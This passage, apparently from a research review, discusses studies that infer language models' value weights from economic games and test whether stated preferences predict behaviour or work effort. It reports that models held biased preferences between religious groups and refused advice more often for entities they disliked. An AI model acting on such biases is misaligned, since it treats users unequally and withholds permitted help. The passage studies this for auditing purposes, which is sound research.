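The observer estimates all of this together, separately for each model and game. Abels and colleagues note that a low contribution could still come from a low weight on the partner's money, short planning or heavy discounting. They varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's rule over 500 scenarios per game to separate these explanations.

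### Models that are told what to value

To check the method, Abels and colleagues assigned goals to the models. They wrote 24 profiles, such as one describing an agent that cares only about its own earnings and one describing an agent that cares equally about money and the environment. One profile describes an agent that cares about nothing, and the other 23 have numerical target weights. The models saw the profiles in words, without the numbers.

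The inferred weights correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. Abels and colleagues also inferred weights from fifteen questionnaires and allocation tasks, ten of them established instruments from economics and psychology, and the correlation was 0.83. Extreme profiles were recovered most clearly. In the games, for example, estimates of the equality weight averaged −0.988 for profiles where it was −1 and 0.982 for profiles where it was 1.

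Intermediate weights came out much less clearly. In the games, the average estimated weight on money was 0.471 for profiles with a target of 1/3 and 0.484 for those with a target of 1/2. The estimates may be this close because a model has trouble giving full weight to three goals at once, rather than because it fails to distinguish two levels of greed. Since the weights must add up to 1, a target of 1/2 means that money has the same weight as one other goal, while 1/3 means that it has the same weight as each of two others. With one other goal, the estimates are close to equal weights on average. With two, the other goals together got a weight of about 0.53 instead of 0.67, so each counted for only a little over half as much as money.

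A more serious problem is that the same profile can produce different weights in different games. The profile for caring only about the environment should produce an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. If the rest of the weight in the last game was on money, the model valued a unit of environmental benefit there at only 0.73 tokens, even though it was supposed to ignore money. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have affected choices differently in each game, that some games may reveal the weights less well, or that the assumed formulas may fit some games badly.

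The targets also don't perfectly match what the models were told. One profile has equal targets for money and the environment, but in its text environmental consequences "receive particularly strong consideration". A model that followed those words would miss the target. Each profile had only one wording, so the experiment can't show how much this mismatch matters.

### Whether the separation improves predictions

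These instructions allow a partial test of the third view. If the models had the intended weights and departed from the best choices only because of their decision procedures, an observer who kept the intended weights and fitted only the procedure should predict choices in new scenarios as well as one who fitted both. Abels and colleagues found that fitting both gave significantly better predictions in every game, on all six of their measures. Fitting the weights while assuming nearly perfect decisions also gave worse predictions overall than fitting both. An observer therefore predicts choices better by allowing for both unintended weights and an imperfect procedure.

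This makes the separation useful, but as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, estimating the weights and the procedure together doesn't establish that the separation is unique. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because a procedure outside this five-number family could produce the same choices from the intended weights.

### From questionnaires to games

When the models had no profile, the weights from the questionnaires differed sharply from those in the games. In the questionnaires, all three models weighted their own money and the other person's about equally, so a was about 0.5, but in every game a was close to 0. The environmental weights were also much lower in the games.

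This is a large difference in practice. Suppose that each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner. The model loses 0.4 tokens and the partner gains 0.8, so if money is all that matters, the value of contributing a token in the last round is

(1 − a)(−0.4) + a(0.8)

This is 0.2 when a is 0.5 and −0.4 when a is 0, so an observer who relied on the questionnaires would expect the model to contribute, and one who relied on the games would expect it to keep its tokens. Abels and colleagues tested the questionnaire weights on the last rounds of all three games, and in every case the models earned more for themselves than those weights predicted. Muse and Qwen in particular left their partners with little in the public goods game.

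Abels and colleagues suggest that choices differ between the questionnaires and the games because the questionnaires present isolated, one-shot decisions, whereas several goals compete in the games. The competition between goals, or the way the prompt presents them, seems more likely to matter than the one-shot format, because the last round of a game is also a one-shot decision in terms of payoffs. Poor planning can't explain the difference in that round, since no rounds follow it, and a change in precision can't explain it because it can't reverse a preference.

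The settings differ in other ways too. The other person in the questionnaires can only receive money, while the partner in the games also makes choices, sometimes selfish ones. A model might also try to score points because it is playing a game. The questionnaires mostly offer tokens for an environmental organisation, while the games offer abstract environmental units, and a model could reasonably give less weight to an abstract unit without any change in its values.

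### From one game to another

Weights inferred from games did better. Abels and colleagues used the model fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting, and compared it with a nearly perfect planner that had the intended weights. The transferred model predicted the chosen number more accurately in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when going from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source for predicting each of the other two games, perhaps because it shares features with both.

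The transferred model also always gave the observed choices a higher probability, but this is a weak test because a nearly perfect planner gives almost no probability to anything except its best option. A single departure therefore counts heavily against it. More informatively, the transferred model's whole distribution of predictions was closer to the actual choices in every comparison, on a measure that accounts for how far apart the numbers are.

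The predictions were for the 23 profiles with targets, where the prompt told the model what to value in both games, so some of the transfer must come from the instructions. The results without a profile are more relevant to a deployed system's own priorities, and they are mixed. The models gave little weight to the partner's money or to equality in any of the games, but they gave more weight to the environment in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool one.

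The transfer also carried over the decision procedure along with the weights, so its success doesn't show that the weights themselves are right. If the procedure distorts a weight by the same factor in every game, the inferred weights will be wrong but still predict well until something removes the distortion.

A better test of the separation would transfer only the weights. The observer could fit the procedure to a few choices in the new game, then compare predictions made with the transferred weights, the intended weights and the weights from a different profile. If the transferred weights predicted best, they would be useful without the procedure they were originally inferred with.

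Showing that the weights and the decision procedure can each change without the other would come closest to deciding the question. For example, a researcher could give the model a table of what every option would do to X, Y and E. This should help it plan and choose consistently without changing what it values. Rewriting its profile should change what it values without affecting how well it plans or how consistently it chooses. The separation would be good enough for most purposes if the table changed only the procedure's estimated parameters and weights inferred before the table still predicted choices afterwards, but not if the table changed the estimated weights as much as a new profile did. Even a success would assume that a table of consequences doesn't alter values, though that's easier to accept than an assumption about the whole procedure.

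### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A much bigger change of setting is from choosing between outcomes to working for them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted utility scales to the answers using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives described by nationality, religion or animal species. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on the experiment, adds that the scales included some disturbing preferences, such as valuing atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

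Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own scale and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome. There were 8,400 such pairs, and other comparisons checked whether anything in the prompt could affect quality.

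| Comparison | How often the first version won, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

So the utilities that predicted nearly every held-out choice had no detectable relation to the quality of the work. The experiment was large enough for this result to be informative, because even at the top of the interval, a preferred outcome would raise the log-odds of winning by about an eighth as much as asking for a strong effort.

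Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Larger differences in utility didn't produce higher win rates, so the differences probably weren't just too small to matter. The models weren't already doing their best, since a plea for effort led to better work than the ordinary prompt did, while the prospect of a preferred outcome did not. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

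### Missing weights or a different context

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate models the way equivalent preferences motivate animals, and that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. Alternatively, the weights may exist but not affect this kind of task.

Consider what an incentive requires. Suppose a model believes that writing more carefully raises the chance of the outcome by q, that the outcome is worth u, and that care has a cost of k. The log-odds of taking care are then b(qu − k), and the difference between a preferred and a dispreferred outcome is

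bq(u_high − u_low)

This is zero if the outcomes have no value to the model or if q is zero, perhaps because the model doesn't believe the sponsor exists. The observer sees only the product of weight and belief, as with the outages that the software agent might cause. A forced choice between two outcomes doesn't involve q.

Models wrote worse for harmful causes, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a model that ignored the promise wouldn't do so. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and a model could have learned to do worse work whenever a prompt mentions harm, whatever it believes about the prize. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes separately instead of placing them on each model's utility scale. Adding them to the scale would show whether quality falls as utility does, or only for causes that models are trained not to help.

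It's also possible that writing doesn't involve comparing outcomes. A model that produces an essay word by word may never compare writing it carefully with writing it quickly, in which case its goal weights wouldn't affect how much effort it makes. A researcher could test this by making effort an explicit choice, letting the model either submit its draft now or revise it for ten more rounds. If the model revised more for outcomes it preferred, the weights would exist but ordinary writing wouldn't use them. If it didn't, even when convinced that revising would help, it would be hard to say that it valued the outcomes at all.

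*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a result closer to this test. When an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the donation. Persistence is more like an explicit choice than quality is, because the model can continue or stop at each step.

A mismatch between the question and the behaviour could produce the same gap. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* raises this problem for personality tests. Earlier studies found that models' descriptions of themselves failed to predict their behaviour, but those studies measured broad traits, which predict specific behaviours weakly in people too. The paper compares such traits with questions about the intention to do one specific thing, which predict behaviour substantially better in people. For an auditor, this suggests asking about the specific choice and setting of interest.

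### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Preferences can predict choices when the two settings are more alike. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model which entity it preferred in every pair drawn from 72 that could receive donations. In separate conversations, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Preferences also predicted how the models would divide $100,000 (0.80 to 0.91), and all five refused more often to give advice when they liked the entities less.

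This is transfer to a new but closely related context. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and the second prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

Slama and colleagues then had the models answer reading questions for a user who would donate the winnings to one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the recipient was one they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

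They found no effect on tasks that required using tools or solving security puzzles, but these tests couldn't have detected one that small. They compared five liked entities with five disliked ones on 53 tool-use tasks and 16 puzzles, running each task five times per entity. Even if all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups could be as high as 1.9 percentage points for the tool-use tasks and 3.5 for the puzzles.

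Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may outweigh the preferences. If so, the preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, which affect answers about the entities but little else. Varying the amount of helpfulness training would help distinguish these explanations.

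Abels and colleagues found that questionnaires failed to predict explicit choices in games. A model that splits tokens evenly on a form but keeps them in a game is making a choice both times, so the idea that preferences predict choices but not the quality of work can't explain this result, although it fits the results on donations and writing.

### Measuring transfer

Deciding whether weights transfer requires a measure of how much predictive power survives the move. Let L be the average penalty for wrong predictions in the new setting, such as the negative log of the probability given to each actual choice. Then a simple score is

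(L_baseline − L_transferred) / (L_baseline − L_refitted)

The baseline ignores the inferred weights, and the refitted model uses some choices from the new setting to predict the rest. For choices between two options, a baseline that guesses 50% every time has a penalty of 0.69. If the refitted model has a penalty of 0.40 and the transferred model has 0.46, they improve on the baseline by 0.29 and 0.23, so the score is 0.23/0.29, or about 79%. An auditor would gain little by measuring again in the new setting if the score is near 100%. A score near zero means that the old measurements predict choices in the new setting about as poorly as the baseline does.

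The deciding experiment would apply this score to models without instructed profiles, in contexts that the researcher assigned at random and left out of the fit. If weights from a single context scored close to 100% in most others, the fixed-weights view would be good enough for practical use, despite the shifts Trhlik and colleagues found. If only a rule fitted to several contexts did well in new ones, that would favour the second view. If neither did well, auditors would have to test each context that matters or settle for bounds.

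Different weights must also predict different choices in the new setting. In the common-pool dilemma, for instance, taking less from the stock can protect it and also raise the player's own earnings. A selfish model and an environmentalist one will often predict that the player takes the same amount, so a transferred model could score well with the wrong weights.
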